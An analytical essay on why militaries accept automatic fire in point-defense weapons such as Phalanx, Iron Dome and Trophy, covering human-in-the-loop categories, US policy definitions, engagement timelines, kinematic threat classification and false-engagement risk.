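# Automatic fire in point defense: why militaries accept it and whether its conditions limit further delegation

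## What is point defense, and what does it mean for it to fire automatically?

Point defense is the protection of one ship, vehicle or small site against weapons already heading for it. The standard case is a warship facing an anti-ship missile that has got past its longer-range defenses and is a few kilometers away. The ship then relies on a fast-firing gun or short-range missile launcher on its deck, which navies call a close-in weapon system, or CIWS. Kunstmann (2025), in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, describes it for the US Navy as the last protection when a threat is "seconds from impact". Armies use point defense to protect tanks from anti-tank rockets and bases from mortar fire.

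Area defense protects a wide region or other units, at longer range. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), classes the US Navy's radar-guided Phalanx gun as point defense and Israel's Iron Dome rocket defense as area defense. The difference affects how hard it is to recognize an attack. An object closing on a ship at missile speed has few innocent explanations, but an area defense system has to distinguish attacks from everything else that crosses the region, including friendly and civilian aircraft.

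Many of these weapons have an automatic mode in which, once a person switches it on, the system selects and fires at targets without anyone approving each one. Dozens of militaries own such weapons, some for decades, while diplomats have spent more than ten years arguing over whether to ban weapons that choose their own targets. Militaries' acceptance of automatic fire here is usually explained by treating point defense as a special case. It is an open question whether the features that make it special will keep limiting what militaries delegate to machines, or only describe the first tasks they delegated.

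### From detection to the next shot

An engagement follows the same steps with any weapon, and a ship offers the simplest example. A radar sends out radio signals and picks up an echo from something in the air (detection). The computer uses successive echoes to build a track, a running estimate of the object's position and motion. The system then separates threats from everything else (classification). Boulanin and Verbruggen summarize how Phalanx does this in three tests: whether the object is getting closer, whether its predicted path ends at the ship, and how fast it is moving. An object becomes a target if it is on a collision course and its speed is between a preset minimum and maximum.

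The system then assigns a weapon. A lone gun facing several missiles only needs an order of priority, and a CIWS generally engages the most imminent threat first. A larger system such as Iron Dome has more to calculate. Its computer estimates where each rocket will land and uses that to judge whether the rocket warrants an interceptor. When the system fires, the computer sets the aim and timing. Finally, the system assesses the result. The radar keeps tracking the target, and if the target is still flying toward the ship, the gun keeps shooting or the launcher fires another missile.

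Machines took over most of these steps long ago, including in weapons that nobody calls autonomous. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) gives the example of a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot never sees the target, even as a picture. A computer identifies it, mostly from radar data, and the missile steers itself after launch. The pilot still judges whether this particular aircraft, or group of aircraft, should be shot down. The dispute over automatic fire is almost entirely about that judgment.

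### In, on or out of the loop

Militaries arrange the judgment in three ways, and the usual shorthand places a person "in", "on" or "out of" the loop.

With a person in the loop, someone chooses each target or specific group of targets, and the weapon engages nothing else. The Pentagon calls such weapons semi-autonomous, even if they operate quite independently after launch. Germany's Wren torpedo of the Second World War ran straight for 400 meters and then steered toward the noise of a ship's propeller, but a submariner had chosen the ship before firing.

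An operator-supervised system, or one with a person "on the loop," selects targets and fires by itself while someone watches and can stop it. Phalanx works this way in automatic mode.

When humans are out of the loop, the system selects targets and fires, and nobody can monitor or halt it. Scharre and Horowitz's example is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition (a flying weapon that circles an area, looks for a target and crashes into it). It searches a wide area for enemy radars, and the crew that launches it does not know which one it will hit.

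Real systems don't fit these categories neatly. Scharre and Horowitz count tank protection systems as operator-supervised, since the crew inside the vehicle can shut them off. Boulanin and Verbruggen found 17 models, all of which run the whole sequence alone because there is too little time for a person to authorize an engagement or even supervise one. Both descriptions are right, because the crew is on the loop over an hour's drive but out of the loop during any single shot. The same is true of ship guns to a lesser degree. Scharre and Horowitz concede that an operator may be too late to prevent a first wrong engagement, though in time to prevent more.

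These terms describe a person's role in the decision to fire, not how sophisticated the weapon is. A landmine is very simple, yet nobody is in the loop when it goes off. Phalanx follows a short list of fixed rules, but in automatic mode it is more independent in this sense than a far more sophisticated missile that needs a pilot's decision.

### The US definition, and why Phalanx meets it

Governments have never agreed on what counts as an autonomous weapon. The official US definition, which DefenseScoop (2023) quoted when the Pentagon revised its policy, covers any weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets" without further action by an operator. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that this is the 2012 wording without the word "human" before "operator", though the Pentagon still defines an operator as a person. The definition also includes operator-supervised systems, whose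 operators can override them.

Phalanx in automatic mode fits the definition. Once a sailor activates it, the software selects targets by applying its tests to whatever the radar detects, and the gun fires at them without anyone having to act in between. The system still fits even though the sailor can stop the gun, because the definition expressly includes systems with an override.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, uses the term differently. It treats supervised systems as a category separate from autonomous ones and describes lethal autonomous weapons as "not yet in widespread development". That is true only if the term excludes ship guns and similar weapons. Scharre and Horowitz excluded them, arguing that a definition that covers large numbers of existing weapons almost certainly misses what is new about future ones. The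 Pentagon included the defensive systems in its definition but exempted local defense from senior review, the extra high-level approval that other autonomous weapons need.

The broader definition seems more useful, though the disagreement is partly about words. Under that definition, militaries have more than forty years of experience with autonomous weapons, including accidents, and this experience is evidence about what happens when machines select targets.

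The same weapon can often be run with or without human approval of each attack, which makes it harder to classify. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but its users have run it so that an operator makes the final decision on each attack. On this view, a weapon is autonomous partly because someone chose to let it act alone. The U.S. Department of Defense's policy directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), is stricter and counts a system with both modes as autonomous. A Phalanx mount is therefore still classified as an autonomous weapon when its crew approves every shot.

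The directive's wording may soon change. The president ordered an update on June 5, 2026, according to Senator Gallego's (2026) letter to the defense secretary, and allowed 90 days for it. In late September, after that deadline had passed, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still described the directive's senior review as current.

### What people still decide

Before Phalanx fires in automatic mode, people have sent the ship somewhere dangerous, loaded the gun, set the range of speeds that counts as threatening and switched the mode on. "Full automation" therefore overstates what the system does on its own. Boulanin and Verbruggen add that users of air defenses generally enter the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft during operations, to mark out zones where it is safe to fire.

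People also decide what kinds of targets the weapon may engage. At sea, Phalanx can defend against fast attack boats as well as missiles. Its land version can engage only incoming projectiles, and Boulanin and Verbruggen attribute the difference mainly to the higher risk of hitting the wrong target or hurting bystanders on land.

Once the system is running, a commander monitors it and can stop it. The people in charge are usually on the ship or base that the weapon protects, so they can reach the hardware if the software fails or an attacker compromises it.

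The Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains this as human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, which is different from manual control of it. The Pentagon also requires clear procedures for trained operators to switch functions on and off. US policy does not require a person in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, although officials often speak as if it did.

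When point defense fires automatically, people give up only their approval of each shot. The officer who turns the mode on approves a rule, roughly "fire at anything that comes at this ship at these speeds", without knowing what will meet it in the next hour. As long as only missiles do, the officer would have approved every shot anyway. But if a friendly aircraft flies like a missile, the gun may fire on it before anyone has a chance to object.

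### The weapons and who has them

Four families of weapon work this way:

- Ship guns throw a dense stream of shells at a missile in its last few kilometers. Phalanx entered service in 1980, and Kunstmann calls it the most widely deployed CIWS.
- Ship missile systems reach further. They run from SeaRAM, which joins the Phalanx radar to a small missile launcher, up to Aegis, the US Navy's main combat system, at sea since 1983. Aegis does area defense as well, and its crews reserve the fully automatic mode for protecting their own ship against cruise missiles.
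- Rocket defenses on land include a version of Phalanx that guards bases and, at the area-defense end, Iron Dome, in service since 2011.
- Tank protection, or an active protection system (APS), fires a small rocket or a shotgun-like blast at an incoming projectile just before it hits. The oldest model in the SIPRI survey dates from 1978. An early Soviet one, Drozd, covered only the 60 degrees in front of the turret, so the crew had to turn the turret to move the protection.

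The idea is older than any of these. Boulanin and Verbruggen trace it to the Mark 56, which Bell Laboratories and MIT's Radiation Lab built during the Second World War. They judge that radars and fire-control computers have improved since then but that the operating principle has not changed.

They counted at least 89 states with automatic air defenses as of 2017, 63 of which had more than one type. Far fewer states made them. The United States produced the most types (11), followed by Russia (8). Tank protection was much rarer. Ten states had developed or bought vehicles with it, and even that count includes the United States, which at the time had never formally fielded such a system.

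Two years earlier, Scharre and Horowitz had found at least 30 nations with operator-supervised defenses in use or in development. SIPRI's count of 89 can't be compared with theirs to measure growth. Its map of air defenses includes both "automatic" and "semi-automatic" systems, and the survey treats the Soviet S-75 missile of 1957 as the oldest automatic model still in use. The larger count therefore probably includes many states whose air defenses require someone to approve the launch. Thirty is the safer minimum for states with weapons that can fire on their own, while 89 is a better indication of how far the underlying machinery had spread. Both figures are now about a decade old.

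### Bounded, defensive and time-critical

The 2012 version of the U.S. Department of Defense's directive briefly states the case for accepting these weapons. It allowed supervised weapons to select and engage targets, other than people, for "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks" on crewed bases, ships and vehicles. A saturation attack uses more simultaneous weapons than the defender can handle one by one.

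That phrase contains three conditions. The defense is bounded because the weapon protects one place and fires only within an engagement envelope, meaning the ranges, directions, heights and speeds at which it is able and permitted to fire. It is defensive because its targets are already on their way to attack. It is time-critical because the attack comes too fast, or with too many weapons at once, for a person to approve each shot. Most of the argument for automatic fire depends on the third condition, since a ship's gun with a small envelope and purely defensive targets could still wait for a sailor to press a button if there were enough time.

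## When is there too little time for a person to approve each shot?

Whether a sailor has time to press that button depends on how far away the ship's radar first detects the missile, how fast the missile flies and how long a person needs to judge it. Rough public figures exist for all three, and the answer varies greatly between weapons.

### How long a missile is in view

Anti-ship missiles often fly only a few meters above the waves, because a ship's radar normally cannot detect anything below the horizon. The radar beam travels in a nearly straight line while the sea curves away beneath it. The usual approximation for the distance at which a missile comes into view is:

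d = 4.12 × (√radar height + √target height)

Here d is in kilometers and both heights are in meters. Multiplying each square root by 4.12 gives the distance from that height to the horizon. The two distances are added because the radar and the missile are on opposite sides of the same horizon point. RF Essentials, an engineering reference, gives the distance to the horizon as √(2 × k × R × h), where h is the height, R is the Earth's radius of 6,371 km and k, usually 4/3, accounts for air bending the beam slightly downward. With h in meters, that comes to 4.12 × √h kilometers.

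If a radar is 16 meters above the water and a missile is at 4 meters, the square roots are 4 and 2, so the missile appears at 4.12 × 6, or about 25 km. At 300 meters per second, a little below the speed of sound, it reaches the ship about 82 seconds later. At 900 meters per second, it takes about 27 seconds. Weather changes these figures. Some layers of air over the sea can carry a radar beam past the horizon, an effect called ducting that RF Cafe's *Radar Horizon Line of Sight* mentions, but they can also hide a missile that is already within range.

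The crew can't spend all of this time deciding, because the ship's interceptor missile needs time to reach the attacker. If the interceptor averages 900 meters per second and the crew wants to hit the attacker at least 5 km from the ship, the interceptor's flight takes 5.6 seconds. It must therefore launch by the time the slower attacker is 6.7 km away, or the faster one is 10 km away. That leaves about 60 seconds to detect, track and decide on the slower missile, and about 16 seconds for the faster one.

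A crew has much less time with a gun. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *MK-15 Phalanx CIWS* (2018) puts the gun's effective range at 1,625 yards, or about 1.5 km, although an official fact sheet on the US government site GulfLINK lists the range as classified. Distances can be even shorter on land, as when someone fires a rocket at a tank from 100 meters.

| Where the clock starts | Distance | Speed | Time to impact |
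|---|---|---|---|
| Missile crosses the radar horizon | 25 km | 300 m/s | 82 s |
| Faster missile crosses the radar horizon | 25 km | 900 m/s | 27 s |
| Missile enters the gun's effective range | 1.5 km | 300 m/s | 5 s |
| Faster missile enters the gun's effective range | 1.5 km | 900 m/s | 1.7 s |
| Rocket leaves its launcher near a tank | 100 m | 300 m/s | 0.33 s |

On January 30, 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx gun against a cruise missile that the Houthis, the armed group that controls much of Yemen, had fired into the Red Sea. *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024) gives the distance as about 1.6 km and the likely speed of such missiles as around 1,100 km per hour, which would have left just over five seconds before impact. US destroyers had stopped earlier missiles at eight miles or more, according to a CNN report quoted in The War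 Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*. At the same speed, a missile covers eight miles in about 42 seconds. The Gravely also carried longer-range weapons, and a defense official declined to tell Military Times why the crew had relied on the gun.

### How long a person needs

People respond fastest when they don't have to think. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) had 1,469 adults press a mouse button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. Their average reaction time was 231 milliseconds, or 213 after correcting for equipment delays. Noticing the target took about 131 of those milliseconds, and moving the finger took the rest. The volunteers knew that another target would appear within two seconds and had nothing to decide.

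A tank crew would react more slowly than people do in the laboratory, and even the laboratory time of 213 milliseconds would barely help them. In that time, a rocket fired from 100 meters away at 300 meters per second covers 64 meters. The defense would then have 0.12 seconds to aim, fire and hit, and the person would have had time to judge only that something had appeared. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite an estimate that a protection system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it was launched from at least 400 meters away. With a reaction time of half a millisecond, the system can stop one from within 10 meters.

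Judging an aircraft or missile on a radar screen takes much longer than a reflex. *Air Threat Assessment*, by Liebhaber and Feher, summarizes studies of US Navy air defense staff who had worked in the control rooms of Aegis ships. The studies identified 18 cues that people use to decide how threatening an aircraft is, and participants typically checked between 6 and 13 of them. The most important were the aircraft's origin, its reply to the identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, intelligence reports, its altitude, its distance from a civilian air lane and the type of radar it was using. Participants checked these cues while also listening to messages, preparing reports and tracking everything else in their area. In the model that Liebhaber and Feher built from the results, an officer starts with those six cues and checks others only if something doesn't fit. Ambiguous targets, for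 which human judgment is most valuable, therefore take the longest to assess.

The studies do not give a time per target, but two captains who fought in the Red Sea have said how long they had. Commander Justin Smith of the USS Mason told CBS that the ship detected ballistic missiles one to two minutes out and that the captain then had 9 to 15 seconds to decide (Rev, *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*). Commander Jeremy Robertson of the USS Carney described checking whether the missile was inbound, whether the ship could reach it and whether any sailors were out on deck. He said the whole sequence took "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" (Nieberg, 2024, *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*). Both captains were recalling the work of trained crews who expected attacks, so a less prepared crew would probably need longer.

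The missiles they described flew at about Mach 5, or some 1,340 meters per second, faster than either missile in the calculation above. At that speed, a minute or two of warning requires detecting the missile roughly 80 to 160 km away. But ballistic missiles fly high, so the horizon hides them for less of the journey. A crew can therefore have more time against a very fast missile that it detects early than against a slower one that stays low.

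By the captains' figures, a person can comfortably approve a shot at the 300-meter-per-second missile while it is far out. The 900-meter-per-second missile leaves about 16 seconds before launch, which is within the range the captains gave but allows for no mistakes. Five seconds is too short for the sequence they described, and 1.7 seconds is far too short.

A person can still approve a shot despite the gun's short range, because the decision can come before the missile is close enough to fire at. If the crew has followed a missile from the horizon, an officer can approve it as a target at 20 km and let the gun open fire once the missile is in range. Against the slower missile, this gives the officer about a minute. Approval becomes impossible if nobody recognizes the missile until it is almost within gun range. Phalanx, as the last layer of defense, exists partly for such cases.

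### One fast missile or forty slow drones

The Pentagon's phrase "time-critical or saturation attacks" covers two ways to run out of time. In a time-critical attack, one fast missile may arrive before anyone can decide whether to fire at it. If the decision takes ten seconds and the missile arrives in five, extra staff don't help. In a saturation attack, there may be plenty of time to make any one decision but not enough to make them all.

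Even slow drones can leave one operator too little time if many arrive together. Suppose 40 of them approach a base at 50 meters per second and the radar detects them at 25 km. They will arrive in 500 seconds. An operator who spends 15 seconds on each drone needs 600 seconds for all 40, and will have finished 33 when they arrive. Two operators sharing the work need 300 seconds.

More generally, if a base has T seconds to judge N targets and each takes an operator t seconds, it needs at least N × t / T operators, rounded up. This formula only works if t is smaller than T. For the drones, it gives 40 × 15 / 500, or 1.2, so two operators are enough.

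A detection range of 25 km is generous for small drones. The Congressional Budget Office's July 2026 report, *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, puts the range of suitable radars at a little over 6 miles (10 km). That leaves 193 seconds at the same speed, and the base then needs four operators. Sensors that listen for a drone's radio link reach about 2.5 miles (4 km), which leaves 80 seconds and raises the number to eight. An army could still supply that many operators. CBO estimates that a company of 66 soldiers, enough to staff one site in three shifts, would cost $6.6 million a year. At that rate, adding one operator around the clock would take three more soldiers and cost about $300,000 a year, compared with $74 million to buy and install a full set of defenses.

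The 15 seconds per drone is an assumption, at the upper end of what Smith described for missiles. It could be too low, since small drones hover, change course and look to sensors like birds or swaying trees. It could also be much too high, since an officer who sees 40 drones flying in formation from enemy territory might approve firing on them all as one group, which US policy allows. But the officer might then also approve firing on a friendly drone flying among them.

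Faster approval would not always help, either. A jammer that attacks one drone's radio channel has to keep jamming that channel until the drone is out of action. CBO expects lasers, which are still in development in the United States, to need tens of seconds on each target. An operator could approve the next shot while the laser is still firing at the previous drone. In that case the base is short of lasers, and removing the human decision would gain it almost nothing.

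Combat in the Red Sea has mostly been less crowded than this. On December 26, 2023, the USS Laboon and several Navy jets shot down 12 drones and 5 missiles over ten hours, by Nieberg's account, an average of one every 35 minutes, though attacks can come in clusters. A larger attack could leave much less time for each target. Russia's S-400, an area defense system, can reportedly engage more than 36 targets at once, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen. A single operator who spent 15 seconds on each of 36 targets would need nine minutes.

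Speed therefore makes individual approval impossible only in the last layer of defense, and even there only if nobody has approved the target earlier. Elsewhere, the shortage of time depends on staffing, sensors and range, which a military can change. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that existing defensive systems are meant to fire autonomously only where the time is "deemed too short" for people to respond. Whether it is too short depends largely on physics for a tank, but for a base facing drones it depends partly on how many operators the military chose to put there.

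### Buying more time

A navy that wants its officers to approve every shot could try to detect missiles earlier. Raising the radar on the ship itself adds little time, because detection distance grows only with the square root of the antenna's height. Doubling that height from 16 to 32 meters adds about 7 km, or 23 seconds against the slower missile and under 8 against the faster one.

Putting the radar in the air gains far more time. Rumbaugh and Karako (2021), writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, report that against a target flying at 300 feet, a sensor 10 feet off the ground has a range of about 25 nautical miles, while one on a tethered balloon at 10,000 feet has a range of 144. For the missile at 4 meters, the horizon formula gives about 236 km from the balloon's height. The crew would then have 13 minutes against the slower missile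 and more than 4 against the faster one, if the radar could pick out such a small object at that distance. It might not, because limits on size, weight and power can make elevated sensors less precise (Rumbaugh and Karako, 2021).

Cost is a bigger obstacle. Breaking Defense's *Costs Of Cruise Missile Defense May Top Benefits, Suggests CBO* (2021) reports that CBO thought an unbroken radar perimeter around the 48 contiguous states would need 124 radar planes to cover 31 patrol areas, 75 tethered balloons, or 78 satellites. Atherton's *Why it’s so hard to defend against cruise missiles* quotes a 20-year cost of $77 billion to $466 billion for even a light defense of a vast area, depending partly on whether the planners wanted 5 or 15 minutes of warning.

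A ship doesn't need a perimeter around a continent, but CBO's numbers imply four aircraft for every one kept permanently overhead, and a navy would have to provide them wherever its ships sail. Balloons are cheaper, but a prototype from JLENS, a US military program to use them against cruise missiles, broke loose in bad weather in 2015 and drifted hundreds of miles before crashing in rural Pennsylvania. The program was already hard to justify, and the accident discouraged further investment.

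A radar that sees farther also detects more objects that are not missiles. CBO's *National Cruise Missile Defense* warns that defenders would have to positively identify a target before shooting because so many civilian aircraft fly over the United States, and that any delay in identification would seriously weaken the defense. Identifying the extra objects would use up some of the time that a better radar gains.

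A tank crew can't gain time this way, because no radar, however high, can detect a rocket before someone fires it. An army that doesn't want its tanks to shoot automatically can instead fit heavier armor, which makes them slower and harder to transport.

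## How does a machine tell an incoming munition from everything else?

Point defenses that fire before anyone can assess the target have to recognize an attack on their own. They do this mainly by kinematic signature, the pattern of speed, course and trajectory that distinguishes an incoming munition from other objects. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that air defenses generally identify threats by just two criteria, trajectory and velocity. These criteria don't depend on what the object looks like or who sent it.

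### From a track to a predicted miss

A computer can use an object's track to work out how close the object will come to a ship if it keeps flying straight. The calculation uses the angle between the object's course and a direct line to the ship. If the ship is moving, the computer uses the object's course relative to the ship.

miss distance = range × sin(angle)

An object 10 km away and 1 degree off a collision course will miss by 175 m. At 10 degrees off, it will miss by 1.7 km. The closer the object is, the smaller the miss that a given angle produces:

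| Range | 1 degree off | 5 degrees off | 10 degrees off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 175 m | 870 m | 1.7 km |
| 2 km | 35 m | 174 m | 347 m |
| 100 m | 1.7 m | 8.7 m | 17 m |

The miss distance includes altitude, so an airliner that passes directly over the ship at 10 km still misses it by 10 km.

An object's closing speed, the rate at which its distance to the ship shrinks, is its speed × the cosine of the angle between its course and the direct line to the ship. An aircraft flying at 300 meters per second on a course 10 degrees away from the ship closes at 295, only 5 less than a missile flying straight at the ship at the same speed. Closing speed alone therefore can't distinguish an attack from a near pass, so the system must also predict how far the object will miss by.

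The accuracy of that prediction depends on the accuracy of the track. Suppose each radar fix can be 10 m off to either side, and the radar starts following a 300-meter-per-second missile at 10 km. After one second the missile has covered 300 m, and two errors in opposite directions could shift its apparent course by 20 m. When the computer extends that course to the ship, the prediction could be wrong by about 660 m. After five seconds of tracking, the worst case is about 120 m. Tracking for longer makes the prediction more reliable, but it uses time that the defense may not have.

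### A ship, a city and a tank

Phalanx applies three tests to an object, of approach, course and speed, but published accounts differ on what counts as a threatening course. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that the system checks whether the object's predicted path ends at the ship. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, describes a broader test of whether the object could maneuver to hit the ship, given its heading and speed.

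The difference matters for friendly aircraft. A jet 10 km away, flying at 300 meters per second on a heading 10 degrees off the ship, would miss by 1.7 km, but a turn gentle enough for an airliner would bring it onto the ship. The narrower test would dismiss that jet, but the broader one might not. A broad test makes sense against missiles that can steer, but it also matches more innocent traffic. The gun's short firing distance limits the problem somewhat. According to NavWeaps, the search radar picks up a target at 10 nautical miles, the tracking radar locks on at 5 miles and the gun opens fire at about 2. If the same jet flew straight until then, it would need a turn about seven times as sharp to hit the ship.

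Once Phalanx fires, it tracks its own shells as well as the target. A shell takes more than a second to cover 1.5 km, and at 4,500 rounds per minute the gun has fired about 100 more by then. The radar measures the gap between the stream of shells and the target, and the computer shifts the aim to close it, a method called closed-loop spotting. The gun stops when the target vanishes from the radar or abruptly changes speed and direction as it breaks up. These corrections improve the gun's aim but not its choice of target, so it would fire just as accurately at a friendly aircraft that met its tests for a threat as at a missile.

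Iron Dome uses its prediction largely to decide when not to fire. Once its motor burns out, an unguided rocket follows an arc that gravity and air resistance determine, so the early part of the flight reveals where it will end. Without air resistance, a rocket that leaves the ground at speed v and angle a lands at this distance:

d = v² × sin(2a) / g

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 meters per second squared. A rocket launched at 300 meters per second and 45 degrees lands 9.2 km away after 43 seconds. Because the formula squares the speed, measuring it 1% too high moves the predicted impact by about 2%, or 185 m. That could put the prediction on the wrong side of a town's edge. The real calculation also has to include air resistance, but the radar can keep correcting it during the flight.

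The system then checks whether the predicted impact point lies in a built-up area and engages the rocket only if it does (Shapir 2013, *Lessons from the Iron Dome*). According to *Iron Dome (Israel)*, a profile by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, militants launched about 4,500 rockets and mortar shells in the 2014 Gaza war. The defenders judged about 800 of them to threaten populated areas and shot down 735. At the profile's estimate of $40,000 to $50,000 per interceptor, firing one at each of the other 3,700 would have cost roughly $150 million to $185 million.

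The share of rockets the system can ignore depends on where they are headed. The National Interest's *Israel Just Put Doubts About the Iron Dome to Rest* covers a later barrage by Islamic Jihad, another armed group in Gaza. Of 975 rockets that reached Israel, 583 fell in open fields or the sea, and the system intercepted 380. About 40% therefore threatened populated areas, compared with 18% of everything launched in 2014. The sources agree that the system ignored a large share of the rockets, but their counts differ even for 2014. Aviation Week's *A Matter Of Perspective* reports an estimate by the Israeli missile defense expert Uzi Rubin that almost 2,200 rockets entered protected areas and that the system assessed roughly half as on course to hit something. That is about 1,100 threats instead of 800.

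A tank's protection system works on a much smaller scale. *A shield that strikes back* (2018), an article from Singapore's defense ministry (MINDEF), describes how Israel's Trophy identifies threats. Four radars cover all directions. The system checks that an object is a real threat rather than, say, a bird, then checks whether it will hit the vehicle, and only then fires. A rocket fired from 100 m away and aimed 1 degree off the tank's center will still hit, because it arrives 1.7 m from the center, which is less than half a tank's width. At 5 degrees it will pass well clear of a tank seen from the front. The system therefore has to measure the rocket's course to within a few degrees in a fraction of a second.

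### Why militaries trust a few physical rules

Three tests are few enough for an engineer to check by writing down which courses and speeds the gun will accept, then flying a target just inside and just outside each limit. By contrast, the air defense model in *Modeling Intelligent Decision Making Command And Control Agents* (2019) grades threats by range, speed, altitude, angle of attack, type and apparent intent. One of its rules is numbered 1,215. Its designers define the extreme cases and let the software interpolate the rest. A navy could simulate all those combinations, but it could hardly test each one with live fire.

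The rules also rely on physics. A missile has to reach the ship to do damage, whoever built it, while ordinary traffic rarely has a reason to head there at missile speed. Boats are too slow, airliners fly too high, and few pilots fly fast and low toward a warship. The problem is simpler still when a system protects only one object. *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2007) notes that navies often fully automate such systems where missiles are the main threat to the ship. An area defense, by contrast, has to consider several protected places far apart, and the evidence about what an aircraft is doing may be spread widely over space and time.

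Navies have also tested the guns against real missiles for decades. NavWeaps describes trials in which a prototype Phalanx on a retired destroyer shot down every missile fired at the ship. In 1977, aboard the USS Bigelow, the system picked out small missile-like targets against nearby islands despite heavy jamming. Tests aboard another retired destroyer, the Stoddard, ran for a year from 1983, and some used live warheads. Further tests aboard the Stoddard from 1985 to 1990 led to new software for targets that dive or turn sharply.

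Such trials are much better at showing that a system hits missiles than that it does not fire at anything else. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, reported in its 2018 review that the Army had put each of three protection systems for armored vehicles, including Trophy, through up to 50 live-fire events. Trophy countered most of the threats, though only under basic range conditions and in simple scenarios. Fifty events are too few to measure rare errors. If a system faced 50 harmless objects without firing at any, its true error rate could still be as high as 6% at the usual 95% confidence level, using the rule of thumb of 3 divided by the number of error-free trials. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 harmless objects without a single error.

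No firing range will supply enough test cases to show that these systems rarely fire at the wrong thing, so confidence that they do comes mostly from reasoning about ordinary traffic and from years of service. *TROPHY*, a page by Leonardo DRS, which markets the Trophy system, cites testing and operational use for the system's "extremely low false alarm rate" but gives no number.

### What motion leaves out

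Roux and van Vuuren divide threat assessment into capability, meaning whether an object can do harm, and intent. Speed, heading and altitude are clues to intent, but Roux and van Vuuren consider intent much harder to judge than capability, and often subjective. In Liebhaber and Feher's summary, the six cues that mattered most to the Navy staff included an aircraft's origin and its IFF (identification friend or foe) reply, and the published Phalanx tests use none of the six.

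Motion doesn't reveal who fired a missile, either, even though Trophy can calculate where a shot came from. This hardly matters for the decision to intercept, because a crew would want to stop a missile that an ally had launched by mistake just as much as an enemy one.

Correct identification matters a great deal when the object has a pilot. The U.S. Navy fact sheet *MK 15* lists high-speed aircraft alongside missiles among the threats that Phalanx evaluates and engages automatically. According to NavWeaps, the system does not recognize identification friend or foe (IFF) signals, and Boulanin and Verbruggen found that IFF is uncommon on such weapons generally. Adding it would help only partly, because IFF can confirm only that an aircraft is friendly. An aircraft that fails to reply may be hostile, civilian, or friendly with a broken transponder. Even Patriot, a long-range system with more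 information, has classified friendly aircraft as missiles.

The tests also don't account for what lies behind the target. A Phalanx shell is effective to about 1.5 km but can fly 5.5 km. Software and mechanical stops keep the gun from hitting its own ship's structure, but they don't protect other ships. In 1991 a Phalanx in automatic mode fired at a cloud of radar decoys and hit the battleship that had launched them, USS Missouri. The problem would be worse on land, where the Army's version fires shells that self-destruct in flight so that live rounds don't fall on friendly areas.

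### Why it matters when the mode is on

The number of mistakes depends on how many harmless objects the system tracks as well as on how good its rules are. Suppose the rules wrongly match 1 harmless track in 10,000. If the automatic mode stays on through a long deployment and the radar picks up 100,000 harmless tracks, the system will wrongly engage about 10 of them on average. If the captain switches the mode on only for one hour of declared threat, and 10 harmless tracks appear in that hour, the expected number is 0.001, or one wrong engagement per thousand such hours.

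Limiting the hours also makes any given match more likely to be correct. Suppose that one real missile arrives whether the mode is on for the whole deployment or only for the hour of threat, and that the system always recognizes it. Over the whole deployment there would be about 11 matches, only one of them a missile, so a match would be right about 9% of the time. During the hour of threat, the same software would be right about 99.9% of the time. Automatic fire is therefore safe partly because the mode is switched on only under threat.

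The figure of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption. Watts and Bode (2021), in *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)*, cover 28 systems and warn that many technical capabilities are not public. The real rate would also vary, because fixed rules don't fail at random. A friendly jet will match every time it flies low and fast toward the ship. Friendly jets are most likely to fly that way during an hour of declared threat, when decoys and debris are also in the air. If the false match rate rose to 1 in 100 during that hour, 10 tracks would produce 0.1 wrong engagements, and a hundred such hours would bring back all ten mistakes. The captain's restraint helps most if someone also keeps friendly aircraft away from the ship while the mode is on.

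Some designs include the level of danger in the assessment. *Modeling Intelligent Decision Making Command And Control Agents* uses a "conflict level" from 0 for peace to 1 for full-scale war, which affects how the software interprets an aircraft's intent. Users set this number from their own assessment of the situation, rather than having the software calculate it from radar data.

### When motion is no longer distinctive

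Slow drones undermine this approach. If an operator lowers the minimum speed enough to include a drone flying at 50 meters per second, light aircraft and many helicopters will pass the speed test too. At still lower speeds, the system also has to distinguish drones from birds and from clutter, the unwanted echoes from waves, rain and land. A drone can also loiter or change course, which makes a straight-line prediction less informative. The system can predict where a rocket will land because the rocket can't steer, but a powered drone could come down anywhere within its remaining range.

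Manufacturers have had to modify all three systems. According to CSIS, Israel upgraded Iron Dome in 2021 to deal better with drones, and the system shot down its first five drones that May. Trophy was designed for conventional anti-tank projectiles and also needed an upgrade for drones, according to Lappin in *Rafael announces Trophy APS upgrade to counter higher threats*. The US Navy had faced a similar problem earlier with small boats and helicopters. The National Research Council's *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) describes an upgrade to Phalanx for such targets that added an infrared camera with a "man-in-the-loop". The camera let a person check targets that the system could no longer identify well enough by speed and course.

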